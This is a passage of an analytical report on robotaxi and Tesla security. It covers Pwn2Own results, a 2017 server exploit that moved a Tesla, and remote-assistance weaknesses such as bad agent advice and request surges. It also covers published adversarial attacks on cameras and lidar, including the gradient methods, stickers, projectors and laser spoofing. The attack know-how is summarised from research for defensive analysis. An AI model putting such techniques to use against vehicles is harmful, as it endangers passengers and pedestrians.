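| Tokyo, January 2026 | Infotainment system, by USB, through two flaws | $35,000 |

*Pwn2Own Automotive 2024* (Childs, 2024) reports that Synacktiv took over a modem and an infotainment system at the Tokyo contest, one on each of the first two days. The modem connects the car to the mobile network, and the infotainment system runs the screen, navigation and music. Both are useful footholds for an attacker, but none of the Tokyo results reached the driving controls.

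The team behind the 2026 attack won only the basic $35,000, as Childs records. Under that year's rules, the same entry could have earned another $100,000 by taking control of one of the car's CAN buses, the shared wiring over which control units exchange messages, and $50,000 more by surviving a restart. The team therefore demonstrated neither, though this does not prove that either was impossible.

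Only someone the owner has let into the car can carry out a USB attack on a privately owned Tesla, whereas a robotaxi carries strangers all day and may have no employee aboard. Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service with Model Ys, so a flaw in that model's infotainment system could matter more there than in a privately owned car.

The Vancouver result came closer to the driving controls. Berard, Imbert and Dehors (2024), in *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors*, explain that the compromised control unit receives signals from the tyre-pressure sensors and lets the owner's phone or key card unlock and start the car. The three Synacktiv researchers could run their own code on it from nearby, without a password, and send any message they liked on the vehicle CAN bus. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025)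 gives these conditions and reports that Tesla fixed the flaw in firmware version 2024.14. Two-person signing would not have stopped this attack, because it exploited a flaw in Tesla's genuine software.

It is less clear what those messages could have made a moving car do. The researchers won $200,000 and a car, according to *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024). The 2026 rules offer $200,000 for control of the vehicle bus, $300,000 for the chassis bus and $400,000 for the "Party" bus. Brakes and steering are usually on a chassis network, so the researchers probably did not reach them.

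The top prize in 2026 was $500,000, for taking over the Autopilot computer remotely with full privileges. Nobody won it, which suggests that such a takeover is hard. But the published results for the three days list only one attempt on any Tesla vehicle computer, the USB attack, so the unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than a series of failed attempts would have been.

Synacktiv produced every vehicle result in the table, which means that much of what the public knows about the security of recent Teslas depends on what one company chose to work on. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day 1* (2025) noted that nobody attempted a Tesla vehicle on the opening day of the 2025 contest. SecurityWeek's *Tesla Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $129,000 at Pwn2Own* (2025) reported that the next day's successful attacks were on Tesla's charger. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive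 2025* (2025), one entrant broke into it with two flaws that Tesla already knew about but evidently had not fixed on the charger used in the contest.

### Has anyone ever taken control of a Tesla?

At the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) hearing on 4 February 2026, Senator Andy Kim asked both companies whether anyone had accessed their vehicles' data or features, or taken control of the vehicles. Peña replied, "Not that I'm aware of." Moravy answered only the part about control, saying "the answer is quite simply no". Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate* (2026) quotes almost the same words. Moravy's prepared written testimony, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not mention cybersecurity.

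The best-known evidence against the claim comes from Jason Hughes, who bought salvaged Teslas and sold their parts. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, Hughes earned $5,000 for reporting a flaw that exposed data about Tesla's charging stations. Then, in March 2017, he combined several smaller flaws to reach "Mothership", the server through which Tesla exchanged commands and diagnostic data with its cars. A flaw in Mothership let him pose as any car in the fleet if he had its vehicle identification number, and he had access to a Tesla database of those numbers.

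Hughes could look up information about any Tesla, including its location, and send it commands. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, gave him the vehicle identification number of his own Model S, and Hughes told him exactly where it was. Hughes then reported the flaws to Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security, and asked for the identification number of a Tesla near Sigel. Hughes was in North Carolina and used the Summon feature to move that car in California.

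At the time, Summon could move an empty car forwards or backwards by a few dozen feet. Hughes could have sent the existing remote commands to any Tesla in the fleet, but he could not have steered a car through traffic because there was no remote command for that. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the rest within days, and paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum.

Moravy's "no" is therefore wrong, as Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control of its vehicles* argued after the hearing. Somebody outside the company used Summon to move a Tesla a few feet without its owner's key or app. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab had taken control more clearly in 2016, when they operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed that flaw within ten days. Nie, Liu and colleagues say in *Over-the-Air* that the lab carried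 out another remote attack in 2017, and their title names the Autopilot control unit among the parts they compromised.

Moravy's claim would be easier to defend if he had meant criminals. Electrek acknowledges that the researchers reported their findings to Tesla and that there is no evidence of a malicious takeover on the road. It also credits Tesla with improving its security since 2017. The article includes no reply from Tesla.

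The Hughes case also shows the limits of the two defences that Moravy described. Hughes did not need to install firmware, so a signature check would not have stopped him, and he did not need to break into the car's driving computer. The server passed on his command and the car carried it out as if the owner had sent it. The attack would not have qualified for a Pwn2Own prize either, because the Tesla category covers computers from the car and not the company's servers.

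A similar flaw could do more damage today. Tesla North reports that in late 2025 Tesla began offering rides in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and no safety monitor aboard. Someone who controlled that service's server might be able to send cars to new destinations as well as move them a few feet. Elon Musk described this danger in July 2017, four months after Hughes's report, when he joked that someone might send every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island.

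### Should outsiders be allowed to test robotaxis?

Waymo has a reasonable case for excluding its cars from the bounty programme. A researcher who crashed a computer in a moving robotaxi could leave the car stopped in traffic or injure somebody, and the passengers and pedestrians would not have agreed to take part. Waymo's security staff could not easily tell a well-meaning researcher from an attacker, so each experiment might trigger a full incident response. A reward might also attract people who are eager but unskilled.

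Ownership also affects who can inspect a car for security flaws. Tesla owners can take their cars apart, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, and riders have no right to open them up.

These arguments justify banning experiments on cars in service, but not excluding the vehicles and the driving system altogether, because researchers can work on a bench or a closed track. Pwn2Own has shown that a company can supply the hardware and learn about serious flaws without endangering the public. Waymo could lend units to a few vetted researchers and pay them for what they find.

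Researchers would also need a safe harbour, meaning a promise that the company will not sue people who follow its rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime, but companies can still sue. Someone who accidentally found a flaw in a Waymo might reasonably decide not to risk reporting it.

Secrecy is probably the harder obstacle. Waymo's sensors and driving software are very valuable to competitors, and a bench unit would give outsiders access to both. Waymo could start by providing only the parts that reveal the least, such as the modem or the computer that checks updates. It could also hire outside testers under contract, and may already do so. They would find some of the same flaws, but Waymo would choose the testers and decide whether to share the results.

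Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told the senators that companies protect their fleets partly by operating them as a "closed universe". Limited access makes an attacker's work harder, but it also keeps away people like Hughes. A determined attacker may still find a way around it. For example, anyone can buy a Jaguar I-PACE, the model on which Waymo built much of its fleet, and study the parts that Waymo left unchanged.

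Peña's answer to the Senate is therefore difficult to interpret. Outsiders have attacked Tesla's cars for years, sometimes embarrassing the company, and Tesla has made repairs in response. Waymo's apparently clean record may reflect better engineering, but far fewer outsiders have had permission to look for flaws in its cars.

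## Remote assistance and the fleet network

In 2017, Jason Hughes moved a Tesla by going through the company's server, without breaking into the car. A driverless fleet depends on its servers far more than a privately owned car does, because bookings, maps and advice from staff all pass through them. An attacker could use this network to send cars bad advice, or could cause trouble just by blocking the advice from staff.

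### How a request for help works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their staff help vehicles from a distance. Interiano replied for Aurora, and the other six letters describe much the same process. Suppose a parked van blocks a robotaxi's lane:

1. The ADS sends a question or a proposed plan to the company's servers, and stays in control of the car while it waits. A jammed signal or a network failure can stop the request from getting out. A prankster can also set up a confusing scene to provoke one.
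2. The servers assign the request to a free agent, the person who will answer it. Waymo's system picks somebody certified for that type of request. If too many cars ask at once, a queue forms.
3. The agent looks at the scene. Zoox's agents get the car's view of its surroundings, its audio and the actions the ADS intends to take, while Motional's get only the exterior cameras and sensors. Late or falsified images could mislead an honest agent.
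4. The agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path. A malicious agent can send a harmful answer at this point, and so can an outsider with a stolen login.
5. The answer travels back to the car. Encryption and authentication should prevent outsiders from reading, altering or forging it. Somebody might also record a genuine answer and send it again later. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride-hailing firms, says its system blocks expired commands.
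6. The ADS accepts the advice, delays it or refuses it. Waymo points to a 2024 video in which a car put off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The last step matters most, because it is the only one that can catch a harmful answer from somebody with a valid login.

Waymo says its agents answer requests within seconds on average, and that the automated driving system (ADS) resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Agents also do more than answer questions. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

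### What the companies told Senator Markey

The table compares the seven companies' answers. Latency is the time data takes to travel between car and agent. Several latency figures come from later correspondence, which appears in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | Encryption | Agent login | Monitoring | Location of agents | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
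|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No details | Unique user ID | Records every session | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Yes, with certificates | Multi-factor | Watches network traffic; records screens | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Yes | "Modern" methods | Threat detection; logs | Nevada | 300 to agent, 80 to car | No |
| Nuro | Yes | "Strong" methods | Logs and audits | United States | 200 | No |
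| Tesla | Yes | Multi-factor, with hardware | Logs all actions; audits some sessions weekly | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Yes, with both ends authenticated | Multi-factor, with hardware | Monitors work devices; logs every interaction | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US, 250 from abroad | No, but has a 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Yes, on a private network | Multi-factor | Supervisors watch live; records inputs | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

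Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity. If that proof is a physical device, an outsider who tricks an agent into revealing a password still cannot log in. A malicious agent can log in normally, so Waymo limits each account to the tools its owner is certified to use, bans personal devices from the operations floor and logs every interaction. Logs help to catch a malicious agent afterwards and may deter one, but they don't stop the agent from sending a vehicle a first bad answer.

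The companies describe these protections in their letters but give no test results, such as how many times testers tried to steal an agent's login or forge a message, and how often they succeeded. Tesla cites a certificate of conformity to ISO/SAE 21434, but this covers its framework for managing security and is little evidence of how well this link would withstand an attack. Waymo cites an audit of its remote assistance programme by the certification company TÜV SÜD. The companies do give measurements of latency, though these are self-reported.

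Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. It has about 70 on duty at any time, half of them in two Philippine cities. Markey's office objects that distance adds delay, that foreign laws may apply, and that these agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. Waymo replies that the agents never drive the cars, and that a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

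The objection about delay is the weakest, because an extra 100 milliseconds is small next to the seconds an agent takes to look and decide. A cyclist at 12 mph covers about half a metre in 100 milliseconds and 27 metres in five seconds, so the ADS has to check the advice against the current scene wherever the agent is. The legal objection is stronger. If an agent deliberately gave a car in Phoenix bad advice, American police would probably find it harder to investigate an agent in Manila than one in Michigan. Waymo's overseas agents also work through outside vendors, which puts another company between Waymo and the people it has to trust.

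### Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's 2 mph tool

Latency matters much more when a remote operator is driving the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows its staff to drive cars remotely, gave no latency figure.

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The car must be stationary or nearly so when the operator takes over, the system first checks the connection and the car's condition, and the speed limit is then 10 mph. Staff can also nudge the car a short distance, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. Several of these functions might be useful to an intruder even without control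 of the steering.

At least for the robotaxis, the letter also contradicts Moravy's statement that nobody can reach the driving controls from outside the vehicle. If the statement covers only intruders, Tesla could support it with test results.

Remote operators have crashed cars despite the speed cap. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla also listed a remote operator as the driver in a later crash in Houston.

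These operators were trying to help, and whatever checks the cars made on their steering did not stop them from hitting a fence and a barricade. Tesla therefore cannot count on the car to overrule a hostile operator. The speed cap does reduce the damage, because a crash at 10 mph involves one ninth of the energy of a crash at 30 mph, but a car at that speed could still seriously injure someone standing against a wall.

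Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. In a February 2026 letter, Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training. An agent who chooses the steering angle and tells the car to go is effectively controlling its movement, unless the ADS can still reject the command, which Waymo does not address in the letter. An attacker could do much less with this tool than with Tesla's system because the car moves slowly and only a short distance, but a car moving the wrong way beside fast traffic could still cause a serious crash.

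### Would the car refuse bad advice?

According to Markey's office, all seven companies said the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. If it always did, a malicious agent could delay a car but could not make it do anything dangerous. Waymo says it validates in every software release that the ADS rejects unsafe paths.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote assistance error in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while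 the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone tampered with the agent's login or connection, so stronger encryption would not have helped. A malicious agent could have sent the same "No" and got the same result. The case is good evidence that bad advice from a remote agent can make a Waymo break a law that protects children.

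The Michigan case is weaker evidence against Waymo's more specific claim, which is about paths, because the agent did not suggest one. An ADS can compare a suggested path with its own sensor data and detect a cyclist in the way. It has much less to check an answer against when it sent the question because those data were inconclusive. This defence is likely to be weakest when the sensor data are ambiguous, which is often why the ADS requests help.

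The incident did not show that an agent could send a Waymo into a pedestrian. The ADS remained in control and could still have braked for a child in its path, though it might have had little time if the child had run out from behind the bus. A hostile agent would also have to wait for a suitable question, because Waymo's agents respond to requests and cannot pick out a car to mislead. We cannot estimate from this single case how often cars act on wrong answers.

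Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or received outdated images, but neither seems likely. Waymo's agents with Philippine licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus still had its stop arms out as the car went past, so an image that arrived a fraction of a second late should have shown them too. The agent more likely looked carelessly or received an unclear image, but the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March.

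Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March.

Asking a second agent would be a fairly cheap safeguard for questions like this one. If each agent gave a wrong answer once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. The actual improvement would be smaller, because both would look at the same images. A second opinion would also prevent one malicious agent from deciding the matter alone, much as Tesla's two signatures guard against one dishonest engineer. However, it would require more staff and lengthen the wait for an answer.

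Waymo could test its defence by deliberately sending the car wrong answers and dangerous paths, in simulation and on a closed track, and counting how many the car acts on. It should report the results for paths and yes-or-no questions separately, since a car might reject every path that would hit a pedestrian and still act on every wrong answer about a bus. Waymo's letter does not say whether its release tests include deliberately wrong answers.

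### When too many cars ask at once

Losing remote assistance can be dangerous even if nobody sends bad advice. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, agents fell behind, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back.

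A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request and together answer 140 a minute. If 170 requests a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than two minutes. Waymo treats its ratio of cars to agents as confidential, but the figures in its letter imply about 43 cars for each agent on duty at the time. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

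Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits in ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, and Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

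Waymo also said its cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). But a few got stuck, and SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city could not easily get the cars moved, because Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said her staff called it 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

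Nobody attacked Waymo that evening, but an attacker could cause the same result without taking control of a car, either by triggering help requests from many cars at once or by preventing the agents from answering. A risk assessment that considers only false messages would miss both methods.

Waymo says a car that loses its connection will find a place to pull over. That fallback may not help when the connection works but no one replies, which was probably the case for many of the cars stranded in December. Aurora's rule is better in this respect because it applies whenever an agent fails to respond. Even that rule has limits in a crowded city, where hundreds of cars might be looking for kerb space at the same time.

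A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society considers what would have happened if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, leaving the cars without remote assistance. It calls on companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications and for overwhelmed agents and retrieval crews. Spreading agents over several sites, as Waymo and Zoox do, protects against a failure at one site but does not help much when the whole fleet needs more answers than its agents can give. Zoox says it also puts fewer robotaxis into service when its agents are too busy, which limits the queue of requests if it is done early enough.

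Waymo now alerts staff when cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the extra information lets cars cross such intersections "more decisively". The company has not published a test of either change. It could stage a surge of simulated requests and report how long the cars waited.

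The blackout marking also needs protection because it makes cars across a district less likely to request human confirmation before proceeding. An intruder who could set it falsely would weaken that safeguard in all of them at once.

Baidu had a fleet-wide failure of a different kind on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that no one was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They attributed the outage to a "system failure", which reveals very little about the cause. The Chinese authorities responded by halting new robotaxi licences across the mainland, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level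 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

### Fifty bookings on one street

Customers can also disrupt a fleet by ordering many rides at once. In July 2025 Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. None of them took the ride, and Waymo charged each a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster’s DDOS Attack* (2025). Walz called it a "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests.

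The story is plausible, but the press accounts all seem to come from Walz, who posted about the prank on social media in October. Bedigan (2025) reports that Waymo shut down its service in the immediate area, and Hong (2026) adds that rides did not resume until the next morning. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment, so Walz is the only source for the number of cars and the length of the shutdown.

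If the account is right, the group spent $250 to close part of a robotaxi service for an evening. Encryption and login checks would have made no difference, because every booking came from a real customer with a valid account. Waymo could limit how many cars it sends to one street or charge more for repeated no-shows. A strict limit would also affect ordinary customers, such as 50 people ordering cars from the same street after a concert.

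## Attacks on cameras, lidar and other sensors

Encryption and login checks do not stop prank bookings, and they also do not stop deceptive signs or laser light, which reach the car through its sensors.

Most published experiments on such attacks use recorded images, simulators or model cars. Two studies presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025 came closer to ordinary driving. In one, stickers that had worked on laboratory software mostly failed to hide road signs from production cars. In the other, a roadside laser hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

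### How an adversarial example works

Software reads a camera image as a long list of numbers, x. Suppose the correct answer is y and the trained model's answer is f(x). The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a change, d, that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), where no entry of d exceeds ε in either direction

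The limit ε keeps the change small. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value can change by more than 8, and a person may not notice the difference.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tried the two standard ways of finding d on small model cars. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Their model's input has 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so tiny changes that all push the answer the same way can add up to a large error. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recalculates the direction after each one, and pulls back any number that has passed the limit. It caused larger steering errors but also slowed the cars' computers, which would make the attack easier to notice.

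In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues used both methods against software that predicts a car's path. They ran the software live in an Audi Q8 at three crossings, without connecting its output to the controls. Without an attack, the predicted paths were off by less than 0.08 metres. The one-step method added 1.8 to 2.9 metres to the error at the end of the path, and the method using ten smaller steps added up to about 8 metres, enough to put a car in another lane.

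The researchers altered the 97 numbers that describe the scene inside the software, rather than anything a sensor picks up. They applied the same limit of 0.05 to distances, speeds, headings and even the flags that mark whether an object exists. Nobody at the roadside could make such precise changes, so the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the path software is than of what an outside attacker could do to it.

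### From an image file to the street

An attacker who alters an image file can set every pixel, but a sticker on a stop sign has to work as the car approaches. At 50 metres the sign is a fifth as wide in the image as at 10 metres, so fine detail disappears. The angle and the light also change, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. At 25 mph, a camera that takes 20 images a second captures more than 50 in the last 30 metres.

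Attackers therefore look for a d that works across many conditions. They maximise the average of L(f(t(x + d)), y) over many values of t, where t is one combination of distance, angle and light. This method is called expectation over transformation, and Shuvo and Hossain (2025) trace physical adversarial examples back to it in *PHANTOM*. Attackers can also prepare for the worst conditions instead of the average. The limit on d also changes, because a sticker can be any printable colour but covers only part of the sign.

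An attack's success can vary sharply with distance. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested one published attack against the detection model it was designed for. The attack hid a stop sign in 88.9% of images taken within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of those taken at 15 to 20 metres.

### Why stickers mostly failed on production cars

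Wang and colleagues tested whether stickers could make cars miss stop signs outside the laboratory. They borrowed or rented four popular 2023 and 2024 car models with cameras that read signs. They reproduced three published attacks, making two versions of each with different detection models, and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They then drove past at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination. They had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on patterns made for one detection model also working on another.

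Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, and the rest always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register it, whereas a false sign has to be registered only once.

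Suppose a car has five independent chances to register a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it all five times with a probability of only 59% (0.9⁵). A false sign that registers just 10% of the time will register at least once with a probability of 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

The researchers also recalculated results for laboratory models to account for memory. The average success rate for hiding a stop sign from unfamiliar models fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, while a false stop sign made with one of the same methods succeeded 64.2% of the time. A developer who tests only for hidden signs could overlook the easier attack. A false stop sign could make a car brake where the driver behind does not expect it.

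Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on them, and the only car that the stickers fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detection software probably mattered more in this small sample. The test also recorded whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car would have stopped.

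### Painted roads, projectors and screens

Shuvo and Hossain designed a road painting that looks like a solid vehicle from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. In the CARLA driving simulator, the painting began to deceive detection software when the car was less than 10 metres away. In good conditions, it deceived the software in every image by the time the car was about 7 metres away. Between 3 and 9 metres, it scored about 71% of the maximum in sunshine and 56% in rain.

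A car that mistook the painting for a real obstacle would brake hard. At 30 mph it would cover the last 8 metres in 0.6 seconds, so it would probably lose no more than about 10 mph before it crossed the painting. The main danger is being hit from behind. A car that also has lidar would have evidence that the obstacle isn't real, because the lidar would measure a flat road.

Projected light can have a similar effect without leaving anything behind. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of a model car moving at 1 to 2 metres per second and steering with one camera. The car steered well away from its normal course, but its computer ran at its usual speed, so a monitor that checks only for computing problems would have missed the attack. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that projected signs have also deceived a vehicle's camera. Daylight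 is a serious obstacle to such attacks, and Shuvo and Hossain note that earlier projector attacks on vehicles worked only at night.

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to divert a self-driving car without causing a crash. They put a screen on the back of the vehicle ahead and changed its pattern according to how the car responded. In the CARLA simulator, the car, which drove using cameras, reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. They also tried the method on a small model car.

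This attack would be much harder to carry out on a robotaxi. The attacker would have to stay directly in front of the car through traffic lights and lane changes. The operator's servers also have the car's planned route and should be able to detect a wrong turn within seconds, although a person or system would still have to respond. The attack also depends on the car steering mainly by camera, which makes it more relevant to Tesla's design than to Waymo's.

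### Interference with the camera itself

An attacker can also disturb the camera instead of changing the scene. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated sound waves that blur the image by shaking the camera's stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference that covers the image with coloured strips. They also added faint patterns that make detection software report objects that are not there.

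Researchers tested two publicly available driving models on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator, and the models' driving scores fell by up to 99%. Both models use lidar as well as cameras, and the researchers left the lidar data untouched, so a second working sensor did not prevent the failures.

The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves it. A car that stopped after a few metres could therefore score as badly as one that kept hitting things, so a 99% drop does not mean that the car crashed 99% of the time. The researchers applied the blur and strips directly to the simulated images and did not show that anyone could produce them in a moving car's cameras.

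### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a lidar can mistake an attacker's laser pulses for its own returning pulses because both arrive through the same channel. False pulses can create a ghost object, which may make the car brake or stop. They can also mask the reflections from a real object, so the car may drive into it.

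Early attacks worked poorly or only at very short range. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying false pulses did not make Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle, because a real vehicle reflects many more points over a wider angle. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes removing a traffic cone from a lidar's data at 2 to 4 metres. The attack in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide a car from a moving vehicle's lidar more than 80% of the time, but only within 4 metres and below 10 km/h.

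In one of the two NDSS studies, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended the range to 110 metres. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar and aimed a laser at it. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds.

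The researchers tested two lidars, each with different detection software. The second has pulse fingerprinting, which varies the spacing of the lidar's pulses so that it can recognise them. The table shows how often the software failed to detect the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar 1, attacked | Lidar 1, no attack | Lidar 2, attacked | Lidar 2, no attack |
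|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, plus another 8 metres for a half-second reaction time. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and the car had relied on the first lidar alone, it would usually have detected them too late to stop.

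There is weaker evidence that the second lidar is vulnerable. At 20 to 30 metres, its software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the laser had an effect. The attack clearly made a difference further away, where it hid a pedestrian whom the software otherwise detected every time.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a free driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres from an inflatable model car, but under attack it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In another test, a ghost wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and kept it stopped until the attack ended. The ghost-wall attack needs a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer lidars randomise their timing.

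The researchers hid a pedestrian from a human-driven car travelling at 60 km/h, and caused a self-driving vehicle to crash at walking pace. They did not show a self-driving car crashing at road speed. That outcome is reasonable to expect if the car relies on lidar alone, but less so if it has other sensors. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces how sensor attacks affect driving, lists four conditions for a hidden object to lead to a collision: the lidar has to outweigh the other sensors, and the deception has to be sustained, at close range and with a moving target.

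### False positions and false radar signals

A false GPS signal can make a vehicle miscalculate its position and leave its route. Waymo's map matching gives its cars some protection, but an attacker can also interfere with the matching. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers used a laser to corrupt the position a robot calculated from its lidar during a long journey. A road car that relied on such a faulty position might drift out of its lane. A robotaxi's motion sensors should reveal a sudden jump in position, but a slow drift would be harder to detect.

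Attacks on radar have received less attention. Another review with the short title *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, including 17 on cameras, 17 on lidar and only seven on radar. In those seven, false radio signals and specially made objects created phantom obstacles, hid real vehicles or changed their apparent speed. Radar is often the best sensor in fog, when cameras and lidar work least well.

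### Do more sensors solve the problem?

Combining data from several types of sensor, known as fusion, is the most obvious defence, because a laser aimed at a lidar does not change the camera image. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree.

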